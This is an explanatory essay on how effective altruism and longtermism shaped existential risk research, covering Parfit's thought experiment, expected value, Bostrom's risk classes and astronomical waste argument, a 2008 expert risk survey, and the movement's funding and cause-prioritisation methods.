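# How Effective Altruism's Focus on the Long-Term Future Changed Existential Risk Research

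## What effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism mean

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. It became a field in the early 2000s, when a few scholars close to transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits) began to treat such events as a single subject. From about 2009, the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money, brought the field funding, researchers and a moral argument. Supporters of this argument hold that if the number of people who may live in the future is large enough, even slightly reducing the chance of extinction can do more good than almost anything else a person might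 attempt.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then doing it. The name also refers to the movement around the project. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, describes it as both a research field that looks for the most pressing problems and the best solutions to them, and a practical effort to apply the findings. The name dates from 2011, according to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, but the thinking behind it is older. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child from a shallow pond should also give up luxuries to save people dying of poverty far away.

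Much of the case for effective altruism rests on how widely the cost of saving a life varies. GiveWell, which studies the evidence behind charities, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend more than $1 million to save one. A donor who cares how many people she helps, and does not mind where they live, has a strong reason to buy nets. *Effective altruism in depth* calls these two attitudes scope sensitivity (attention to how much more good some acts do than others) and impartiality (giving no extra weight to people because they are near or similar to oneself). The movement also asks its members to change their minds when the evidence changes, and to remember that money spent on one cause cannot be spent on another.

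Impartiality helped lead effective altruists from funding bednets to working on existential risk. If a person's suffering counts equally wherever they live, it may also count equally whenever they live, in which case the interests of people not yet born matter too. Effective altruists choose among causes as different as malaria, factory farming and human extinction by asking how large each problem is (importance), how much extra effort would reduce it (tractability) and how little others are already doing about it (neglectedness).

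These ideas do not amount to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, told the political theorist Yascha Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people sometimes confuse effective altruism with utilitarianism. Mounk suggested that someone who gives to her home town may not be trying to do the most good in the world. MacAskill agreed that gifts can express gratitude or loyalty. He claimed only that the wish to help the world at large should be part of a well-off person's motivation, which is less than a utilitarian would ask. The movement's introduction also rejects the idea that good ends justify any means.

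In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies by two researchers in the field, Beard and Torres (2024) report that most effective altruists are utilitarians or lean that way, although people don't have to be utilitarians to take part. An argument can therefore be widely accepted within the movement even if it rests on premises that many people outside it reject.

### Existential risk

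An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of the field still uses wording from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of an adverse outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk is therefore the narrower term. Hear This Idea's podcast write-up *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* gives two examples of existential catastrophes that leave people alive: a permanent dystopian political order and an irreversible collapse into pre-civilised ways of living.

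Global catastrophic risk is a looser category, and scholars define it in several ways. One definition that Beard and Torres quote sets the threshold at the death of roughly 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people today), or comparable damage. An existential catastrophe differs in being permanent, however many people die. A plague that killed 10% of the population would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, because the survivors might rebuild and their descendants might still achieve whatever humanity would otherwise have achieved. If civilisation stopped developing for good, well short of what it could have become, that might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died early.

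The word "potential" makes the definition depend on a value judgement. Two people can agree on every fact about a possible future and still disagree about whether it squanders humanity's potential, because they differ over what humanity should become. Extinction leaves less room for this disagreement, which may be one reason so many of the arguments use it as their example.

### Parfit's three outcomes

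The best-known case for treating permanence as so important is older than the field. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Few would dispute that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed most people would pick the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone was "very much greater".

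Parfit's judgement rests on the future that extinction would prevent. Judged by deaths alone, he would be wrong, because in a world of eight billion people a war that kills 99% takes 7.92 billion lives, and killing the remaining 1% adds only 80 million. But the Earth, he noted, will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the war that kills 99% recover, nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead of them, whereas if nobody survives, all of that future is lost. He compared this possible history to a day of which only a fraction of a second has passed; 5,000 years out of a billion corresponds to roughly 0.4 seconds in 24 hours.

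The comparison assumes that the survivors of the war that kills 99% could eventually recover. If they never could, that war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the gap between it and extinction would be smaller. Hear This Idea states this assumption explicitly when it retells the example.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. People in the other group see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. Hear This Idea adds reasons that do not depend on the quantity of good things lost. One is that earlier generations trusted later ones to continue their work, and extinction would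 betray that trust. This supports Parfit's ranking, since only the war that kills everyone leaves nobody to continue the work. Another is that billions of people would die, perhaps in anguish. That is a powerful reason to prevent either war, but it does not show that the second step is the bigger one.

How far we should agree with Parfit also depends on whether it is a loss when people who would have had good lives never exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total, so adding happy lives improves it. Extinction is then bad because of both the deaths it involves and all the happy lives it prevents. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude by writing that utilitarians are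 "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

### Expected value

A government that pays for vaccine research or negotiates an arms treaty changes only the probabilities of different outcomes, whereas Parfit compared outcomes as though somebody could choose among them. To compare changes in probability, effective altruists use expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3.

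The outcomes can also be measured in lives instead of pounds. Suppose a coastguard has one boat. If she sends it north, it will certainly rescue 10 people. If she sends it south, it has a 1% chance of reaching a sinking ship in time and rescuing all 2,000 people aboard, and a 99% chance of rescuing nobody.

- North: 1 × 10 = 10 lives.
- South: (0.01 × 2,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 20 lives.

The southern course has twice the expected value, but 99 times out of 100 it saves no one. If the coastguard faced the same choice 10,000 times, always going south would save about 200,000 people and always going north exactly 100,000, so the average seems a sensible guide. In a single choice, the result need not match the average. Humanity can go extinct only once, so decisions about extinction seem more like the single choice.

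Calculating expected value is only arithmetic. Expected value theory is the further claim that a rational person should choose the option with the highest expected value. Someone can reject that claim and send the boat north while still accepting that 20 is more than 10.

The calculation also requires a probability. A lottery's printed rules provide one, but there is no record of past human extinctions from which to work out how often they happen. Effective altruists usually rely on the Bayesian view, which Beard and Torres describe as treating probabilities as degrees of belief that can be revised as evidence comes in. This allows a researcher to assign a probability to any event, however little they know about it, but the answer can then depend on a guess. If the coastguard's true chance of reaching the ship were 0.5% instead of 1%, the two options would have the same expected value, and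 at any lower chance the certain rescue would have the higher expected value.

In 2015 the researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They had in mind cases such as a global totalitarian state that eventually falls. If such a state took power and humanity had only a 1% chance of ever escaping it, nobody using Bostrom's definition could tell whether an existential catastrophe had happened until it was clear whether the loss was permanent. Under the newer definition, the catastrophe would have happened on the first day, because most of what people could reasonably expect from the future would be gone, even if a revolution later restored it.

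### Longtermism

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism, roughly, as the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, when people who held such views had no convenient name for them. Because the definition says "a" key priority rather than "the" key priority, a longtermist in this sense can think that poverty or animal suffering deserves just as much attention.

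Strong longtermism goes further and holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today. Greaves and colleagues, who defended this view in a 2021 chapter, were willing to draw the line between the near and the far future at about a hundred years. On their view, near-term effects matter mainly for what they lead to after that.

Greaves and colleagues base their case on the factual premise that the future could contain an enormous number of people and the moral premise that the importance of an event does not depend on its date. They ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, with no other consequences, and they think it clear that one should save the two. Economists often count a future pound for less than a present one. Greaves and colleagues accept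 this for money, because people expect to be richer later and an extra pound does less for the rich, but they see no such reason to discount pain.

Longtermism and concern about existential risk often go together, but neither requires the other. A mother who fears that a pandemic may kill her children has enough reason to support prevention, even if she has no opinion about the distant future. A longtermist may think extinction unlikely and work instead for a trajectory change, a lasting improvement in how good the world is at each later time, for instance by changing the values or political institutions that later generations will inherit. An effective altruist who donates only to malaria charities may have no interest in longtermism or existential risk.

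### Three waves of research

These ideas reached the study of existential risk at different times, so Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves". Transhumanist hopes for the future shaped the first, which they date from Bostrom's 2002 paper. The second came with the growth of effective altruism after 2009 and its promotion of longtermism. In the third, researchers have drawn on fields such as disaster studies and environmental science to study how weaknesses in global systems could combine to produce a catastrophe. Beard and Torres distinguish the waves by how researchers define their terms, what they value, how they classify risks and which methods they use. For example, Bostrom's definition of existential risk belongs to the first wave and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's to the second, while many researchers in the third prefer to speak plainly of extinction or the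 collapse of civilisation.

Beard and Torres say that the waves are not cohesive groups, that none has replaced another, and that many scholars have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind. Their evidence supports this. Most first-wave researchers embraced effective altruism, and when Beard and Torres wrote, with the third wave already under way, effective altruists with longtermist convictions still made up a large part of the field, perhaps a significant majority. They also include Bostrom in their account of the third wave, for his scheme for classifying civilisation's vulnerabilities, though they think it keeps the older focus on single hazards.

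It is one reading of the history, and its writers took part in what they describe. Beard works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose researchers produced one of the third wave's main frameworks. Émile P. Torres is a prominent critic of longtermism, and the account of the third wave includes Torres's work on people who might deliberately cause a catastrophe.

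## Existential risk research before effective altruism, 2002–2008

For decades before existential risk became a field, scientists had warned that particular technologies might end human life. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent figures published a manifesto on the hydrogen bomb. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described nuclear winter in a magazine, explaining that soot from burning cities would block out the sun and harvests would fail across the world. Beard and Torres note that this earlier work tended to deal with one danger at a time and focus on the deaths it would cause. In 2002 Bostrom grouped the dangers into one category, defined by the future that humanity would lose.

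Nick Bostrom did his early work on existential risk among transhumanists. He had helped write *The Transhumanist FAQ* in 1999, and in April 2001 he presented an early version of his 2002 paper "Existential Risks" in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation (nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

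### Four ways to lose a posthuman future

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover permanent ruin as well as death. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be "extremely horrible" but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

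Bostrom hoped that humanity would one day fulfill its potential and become "posthuman", by which he meant technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. His four classes of existential disaster, whose names echo a T. S. Eliot poem, are four ways humanity could fail to reach that future.

| Class | What happens | Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
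| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war; an engineered virus; self-replicating robots the size of bacteria |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but can never become posthuman | A collapse after people have used up the easily mined fuels and metals; a world government that halts progress |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable | A mind copied from a brain into a computer outgrows everyone else and takes power; a repressive global regime |
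| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything of value | Evolution favours beings that have given up whatever people now care about |

Bangs depend least on the posthuman goal, since almost anyone can regret extinction. But Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life", not human beings, so it would not be a bang if posthumans peacefully replaced *Homo sapiens*.

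Whether an outcome counts as a crunch depends entirely on the goal of becoming posthuman. One of Bostrom's examples is "technological arrest", in which the engineering proves so difficult that nobody ever does. Under his definition, a million years of peace, health and freedom with roughly the technology of 2002 would be an existential disaster, though many readers would call it a triumph.

Bostrom admitted that to recognise a shriek, someone must first decide which posthuman futures are desirable. He raised the possibility, without settling the question, that a desirable future has to include most of the people alive today. If so, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then.

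Whimpers could happen only after posthumanity had arrived. Bostrom reasoned that digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve quickly. Minds that used some of their resources for play or other unproductive activities might then lose out to minds that used everything to compete. He thought only a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, might be able to prevent this.

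### Safety without giving up the technology

Bostrom feared the same technologies that transhumanists needed. He ranked the possible bangs roughly by likelihood, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, and fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any person). Asteroids and runaway global warming came last.

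Beard and Torres recall that the computer scientist Bill Joy, faced with similar dangers in 2000, had proposed that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Bostrom rejected this as a permanent solution because a civilisation that never developed the technology would have suffered a crunch. He also doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on anything profitable and easy to hide. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that vaccines, for example, arrive before new biological weapons. He wanted superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could help people deal with the other risks. He argued that, in the extreme case, a powerful country or coalition should be ready to use force against a state that refused to regulate a technology capable of destroying the biosphere.

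Bostrom summed up his priorities in a rule he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any outcome without an existential disaster. Because he counts crunches and shrieks as existential disasters, following the rule means trying to prevent not only extinction but also a future in which humanity stays contentedly at today's level of technology forever.

Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever people do, so every act's worst possible result includes extinction. Under maximin, people should therefore choose whichever act is best if everyone is about to die, which Bostrom joked meant that we should all start partying. Maxipok avoids this problem because it depends on how likely the disaster is. It is still crude, because it counts a barely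 acceptable future and a magnificent one as equally good. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims besides preventing existential disaster.

### Astronomical waste

A year later Bostrom tried to put a number on what was at stake. Sagan had already estimated that 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity survived on Earth for another 10 million years. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered people spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and asked how many lives humanity loses for each century that it delays settling there. His estimate runs as follows:

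1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A computer that drew on all the power of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, which makes 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ for all the stars together.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so the computers could run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

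This estimate assumes that a simulated mind can have a life worth living. For readers who doubted this, Bostrom gave a more cautious version in which about 10¹⁰ biological people live around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion (10¹³) fewer lives. He did not insist on the exact figures, and he returned to the calculation, along with other estimates, in 2013.

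Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even if each second's delay in settling space means ten trillion fewer lives. A delay only postpones settlement, whereas an existential disaster prevents it for good. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

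He gave this result without the algebra, which is short. Let *p* be the probability that humanity settles the supercluster, *T* the number of years it could live there if it started now, and *v* the value of each of those years.

- Expected value with no delay: *p* × *v* × *T*
- Expected value after a delay of *d* years that makes success one percentage point likelier: (*p* + 0.01) × *v* × (*T* − *d*)

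Waiting is better whenever *d* is less than 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01). Because *p* + 0.01 is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so if *T* is a billion years, waiting is better for any delay under 10 million years. If *p* + 0.01 is 0.5, the limit is 20 million years.

The value of each year, *v*, cancels out, so only the length of the future matters to the choice between safety and speed, not whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ minds or ten. The huge populations do matter in comparing existential risk reduction with an unrelated good deed, such as buying bednets. Bostrom also overstated his case when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of success outweighs any effect on its timing. With a billion years ahead, a one-year delay outweighs any gain in probability smaller than about one in a billion.

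Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up across people, and that it does not shrink with distance in time. He thought the conclusion could survive somewhat weaker assumptions, such as some discounting of the future. But it needs a discount rate that is close to zero or falls towards zero over time. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before and *p* is 0.5, one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about two years, not 10 million.

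For "standard utilitarians", who accept the total view, he concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He acknowledged that people with a person-affecting view would also have reason to care about the speed of technological development. The calculation did not show how anyone could reduce the risk by that percentage point, so the field still needed a way to study particular threats.

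### Tracing each threat from cause to catastrophe

Researchers borrowed their method from the scientists who had warned about nuclear winter. Beard and Torres call it the "etiological approach", after the medical word for the study of causes. A researcher picks a threat, traces the steps from its trigger to a global catastrophe, and looks for a step that somebody could block. In a nuclear winter, for example, war leads to firestorms, which put soot into the upper atmosphere, and the soot causes famine.

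*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) has 22 chapters by specialists, most of whom covered one threat each. The editors sorted the threats into risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts. Asteroids are well suited to being studied as a separate threat, because astronomers can look for them years in advance and engineers could probably build something to push one off course. An asteroid one or two kilometres across could disrupt civilisation, and one ten kilometres across would probably have a good chance of killing everyone. NASA was then giving about $4 million a year to Spaceguard, a project that aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across by the end of 2008.

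Nobody can stop a volcanic super-eruption, so researchers have to look for ways to limit the harm that follows. About 75,000 years ago, a volcano at Toba, in Indonesia, threw enough ash and fine particles into the air to cool the land by 5–15°C. By some estimates, the human population dropped to about 4,000. After a similar eruption today, most of the danger would come from several years of failed harvests, and the world's grain stocks would last about two months. Governments could reduce the death toll by storing more food.

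Larger food stores would also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, both of which would darken the sky in much the same way. Bostrom and Cirkovic argued for studying the threats together partly because of such shared causes, and partly because a precaution against one danger can create a new one. They warned that their three categories were "for convenience only", since even with an earthquake, most of the harm depends on where and how people build. They added that much of the damage from many disasters comes afterwards, when social order breaks down.

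The volume also included a rough test, suggested by the legal scholar Richard Posner, of whether a government spends enough on preventing a disaster. The test compares that spending with the harm the disaster would do. A government that spends $1 million a year to prevent $1 billion of damage acts as though the annual chance of disaster were about 1 in 1,000. If that chance seems too low, the government may be spending too little. Bostrom and Cirkovic added that the test can mislead, because $1 million may already pay for every useful precaution.

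Beard and Torres argue that the cause-by-cause method works only if a disaster can happen in just a few ways, each simple enough to model. An asteroid impact meets this condition better than almost any other risk in the volume. But suppose a pandemic strikes during a war, closes ports and turns a poor harvest into a famine. Removing any one of these causes might not prevent the collapse, and a specialist in any one of them might not foresee it.

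### Estimating the odds

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the chance of disaster. The direct way is to give each threat a probability and add them up. The indirect way is to reason from general facts, such as the fact that we see no sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that most of them destroy themselves.

The best-known indirect argument is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length in 1996. It assumes that each of us should reason as though we were picked at random from all the people who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 if the final total is 200 billion, but 1 in 1,000 if it is 100 trillion. Our early position therefore favours the shorter history by 500 to 1, although someone who began with strong reasons to expect a long future could still expect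 one. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to apply the argument to our actual situation, and Beard and Torres report that people outside the field are generally sceptical of such reasoning.

Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though he gave no time frame. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%, a figure that Beard and Torres think has little scientific value.

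In July 2008 researchers met in Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
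| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Participants thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but that AI was a hundred times as likely as a pandemic to kill everyone. For AI, the median estimate was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many participants expected an AI capable of killing a billion people to be capable of killing everyone. The rows overlap, since a nuclear war is also a war, so adding them would count some deaths twice.

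Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have meant these as zeros, and counting them that way could have lowered the medians. They also warned of cognitive biases and did not say how many people had answered. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably worry about it more than other experts do. The 19% figure reflects what one group of interested people believed in 2008 and is weak evidence of the true risk.

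### What the research left out

The posthuman goal influenced which dangers received attention. In 2002 Bostrom classed moderate global warming as endurable. He left biodiversity loss and supervolcanoes off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to end human life, although the 2008 volume described the Toba eruption as perhaps the worst disaster in human history. He also advised against letting crunches, such as resource exhaustion, play "a dominant role" in people's thinking. Bostrom and Cirkovic admitted that large-scale conventional war deserved a chapter in their book but did not get one. Asked to name other risks on the Oxford questionnaire, several participants wrote in climate disasters, resource shortages and a totalitarian world government. Some also recommended preparing for whole categories of disaster instead of one type at a time, an approach that the cause-by-cause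 method did little to encourage.

Beard and Torres think that the field's dependence on transhumanism and total utilitarianism kept its concerns narrow and put off possible allies. They argue that most people would find it absurd to organise research around filling the universe with posthumans. They cite no poll, but passages that would have repelled an outsider are easy to find. Bostrom, for example, wrote that the World Wars and the Black Death, however tragic for their victims, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not changed humanity's long-term fate.

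Someone who rejected both doctrines could still have wanted NASA to look for asteroids. In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic accommodated such readers. They counted any disaster that killed 10 million people as a global catastrophe, and they acknowledged that how much worse extinction would be depends on how much people who may never exist should count, which is disputed.

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. He suggested that scholars had neglected the subject because it was depressing and speculative, it crossed too many disciplines, and many of the worst dangers came from technologies people had only recently begun to understand. He added that donors get less satisfaction from preventing a disaster that has not yet hurt anyone. But he also saw an advantage in the field's small size, because a million dollars that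 would hardly be noticed in the cause of world peace could make "a vast difference" to the amount of research on existential risk.

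## How effective altruists came to study and fund existential risk, 2009–2022

Much of the money that Bostrom wanted for existential risk research eventually came from effective altruism, a movement whose first members had promised to fight poverty. Several of its founders were interested in human extinction from the beginning, but large grants for studying it came only in the second half of the 2010s.

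### Pledges, charities and careers

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York. They had been part of a group of finance colleagues who wanted to know which charities did the most good and found that good data was often missing. That same year Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If he lived like a student on a professor's pay, he could give away about £1 million over his life, enough to cure 42,000 people.

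In November 2009, Ord launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Members pledged at least 10% of their income to whichever organisations could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries. According to the EA Forum, 64 people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million between them.

In 2011, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, another Oxford student, started 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation named after the rough number of hours in a working life. They first became known for "earning to give", the idea that a banker who donates much of her salary may do more good than she would by working for a charity. Later that year, 17 people voted on a name for an umbrella organisation for both projects, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. They had not planned to use the name in public, but people soon applied it to the whole movement.

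80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* still begins with the case for helping people in poor countries and points out that only 5% of charitable donations in the United States go to international issues. A donor can do more good abroad partly because so few others give there. Effective altruists later used the same reasoning to argue for work on existential risk.

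### Was there a late pivot?

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) argued that the movement had always talked about global poverty to newcomers and the public, while core members discussed AI and existential risk among themselves. Gleiberman analysed 4,836 texts by effective altruists and allied groups, including web pages that their owners had since deleted. She rejected the account many journalists gave in 2022, that the movement had abandoned malaria nets for concerns that belonged in science fiction. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, for example, reported that longtermism had recently moved from the movement's fringes to its fore.

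Her evidence about the founders is strong. Ord was already working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with showing him how to compare charities using public health statistics, had argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way for donors to save lives. Nick Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and the following year won an essay contest at Bostrom's institute with a paper on existential risk.

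Many early members also met online, on a utilitarian forum called Felicifia and on two blogs about clear thinking, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The blogs' readers, who became known as rationalists, had long worried about dangerous AI. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and often accept them.

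What ordinary members wanted is harder to infer from these texts. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, respondents could choose several causes; 71% supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. This suggests that many members already knew about existential risk.

Gleiberman's texts also don't establish why the founders talked mostly about poverty in public. She notes that Beckstead presented himself to the media as a campaigner against poverty while writing a thesis about the far future. That could have been a recruitment strategy, or he may have believed in both causes and chosen the one that was easier to explain on television. Gleiberman accepts that effective altruists who embrace longtermism do so out of genuine conviction.

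Funding for long-term causes came later than the ideas behind them. Before 2014 GiveWell directed funds only to global health and development. In 2011 it formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and started GiveWell Labs to look for unproven projects that might do exceptional good. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate organisation, later called Open Philanthropy, in 2017. According to *Historical EA funding data*, one observer's tally of published grants, Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015. By 2016 it had made AI safety a priority.

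At about the same time, around 2016 or 2017, the movement's leaders began to support work on AI safety and existential risk more openly, according to Gleiberman. Beckstead's 2013 thesis had supplied much of the argument for longtermism four years before MacAskill proposed the name, though Beard and Torres credit the thesis with the word itself.

So funding and publicity shifted toward the long-term future, but the founders had already considered it before then. Many members did change their priorities, and 22% of respondents to the 2019 survey said they had switched from another cause to existential risk or the long-term future since joining. By 2022, respondents rated AI risk about as highly as global poverty.

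These surveys can't show how much of the change came from persuasion. Gleiberman reports that many people who objected to the new emphasis gradually left after 2018. If supporters of global health leave and the rest stay, the average member will care more about existential risk even if nobody has been persuaded. The questions also varied, so the 54% in 2014 is not comparable with the ratings in 2022.

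### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A charity evaluator can compare two bednet suppliers by how many deaths each prevents per dollar, but nobody can count the extinctions a research institute has prevented. To compare such different causes, effective altruists score each one on its importance, tractability and neglectedness, a method that Beard and Torres credit Open Philanthropy with first developing.

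In its mathematical form, the method multiplies three ratios:

- **Importance** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars spent

Multiplying the three factors cancels out "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra dollar. The method therefore breaks one hard question into three that may be easier to answer.

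Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on reducing one of two threats. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century | 3% | 1% |
| Current annual spending on prevention | $3 billion | $10 million |
| Importance: percentage points of risk removed by solving 1% of the problem | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Tractability: percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in spending | 0.1 | 0.1 |
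| Neglectedness: percentage increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.033 | 10 |
| **Product: percentage points of risk removed by an extra $1 million** | **0.0001** | **0.01** |

Threat A is three times as likely as threat B to cause a catastrophe, but a donor with $1 million does 100 times as much good by funding work on B. The donation increases spending on B by a tenth, but adds very little to the $3 billion that others already spend on A.

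The advantage shrinks as other donors arrive. If tractability stayed the same and annual spending on B rose to $1 billion, an extra $1 million would reduce both risks equally. A ranking of causes can therefore go out of date even if the risks don't change.

The example assumes that each 1% increase in spending would solve the same share of either problem, even though 1% costs $100,000 for B and $30 million for A. A sceptic should question this assumption. It may be reasonable if researchers do the cheapest and most useful work first, because the best projects on A would then already have funding. But donors may be neglecting B because nobody knows how to reduce it. In that case its tractability could be close to zero, and extra money would achieve little even though few others fund it.

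Sadoff argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* that effective altruists should stop treating AI safety as a primary cause. She notes that 80,000 Hours gave AI only 4 out of 8 for solvability and expected that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by just 1%.

Because the method multiplies all three factors, a threat can score low on one and still rank first. If a 1% increase in spending on threat B solved only 0.01% of the problem, a tenth of the figure in the table, B would still be the better choice by a factor of ten. Sadoff has a stronger point when she says that speculative threats benefit from weaknesses in the model. The importance of AI risk depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so a generous guess can outweigh low scores on the other factors.

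### Why AI and pandemics came first

According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists put AI safety first without necessarily thinking AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. They thought their money and time would achieve more in AI safety because governments and other donors had neglected it compared with nuclear security and climate change. Effective altruists also judged that the most extreme biological risks needed more resources. Earlier existential risk researchers had paid relatively little attention to these risks.

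Climate change scored low on two of the three factors. Many other people were already working on it, and effective altruists who cared mainly about extinction considered it less important. MacAskill regards it as a serious danger to people alive today, but MIT Technology Review reports that he counts it as an existential threat only in an extreme form that destroys agriculture. Someone who gave more weight to the people climate change will harm this century would rate it as more important, and might reach a different ranking with the same method.

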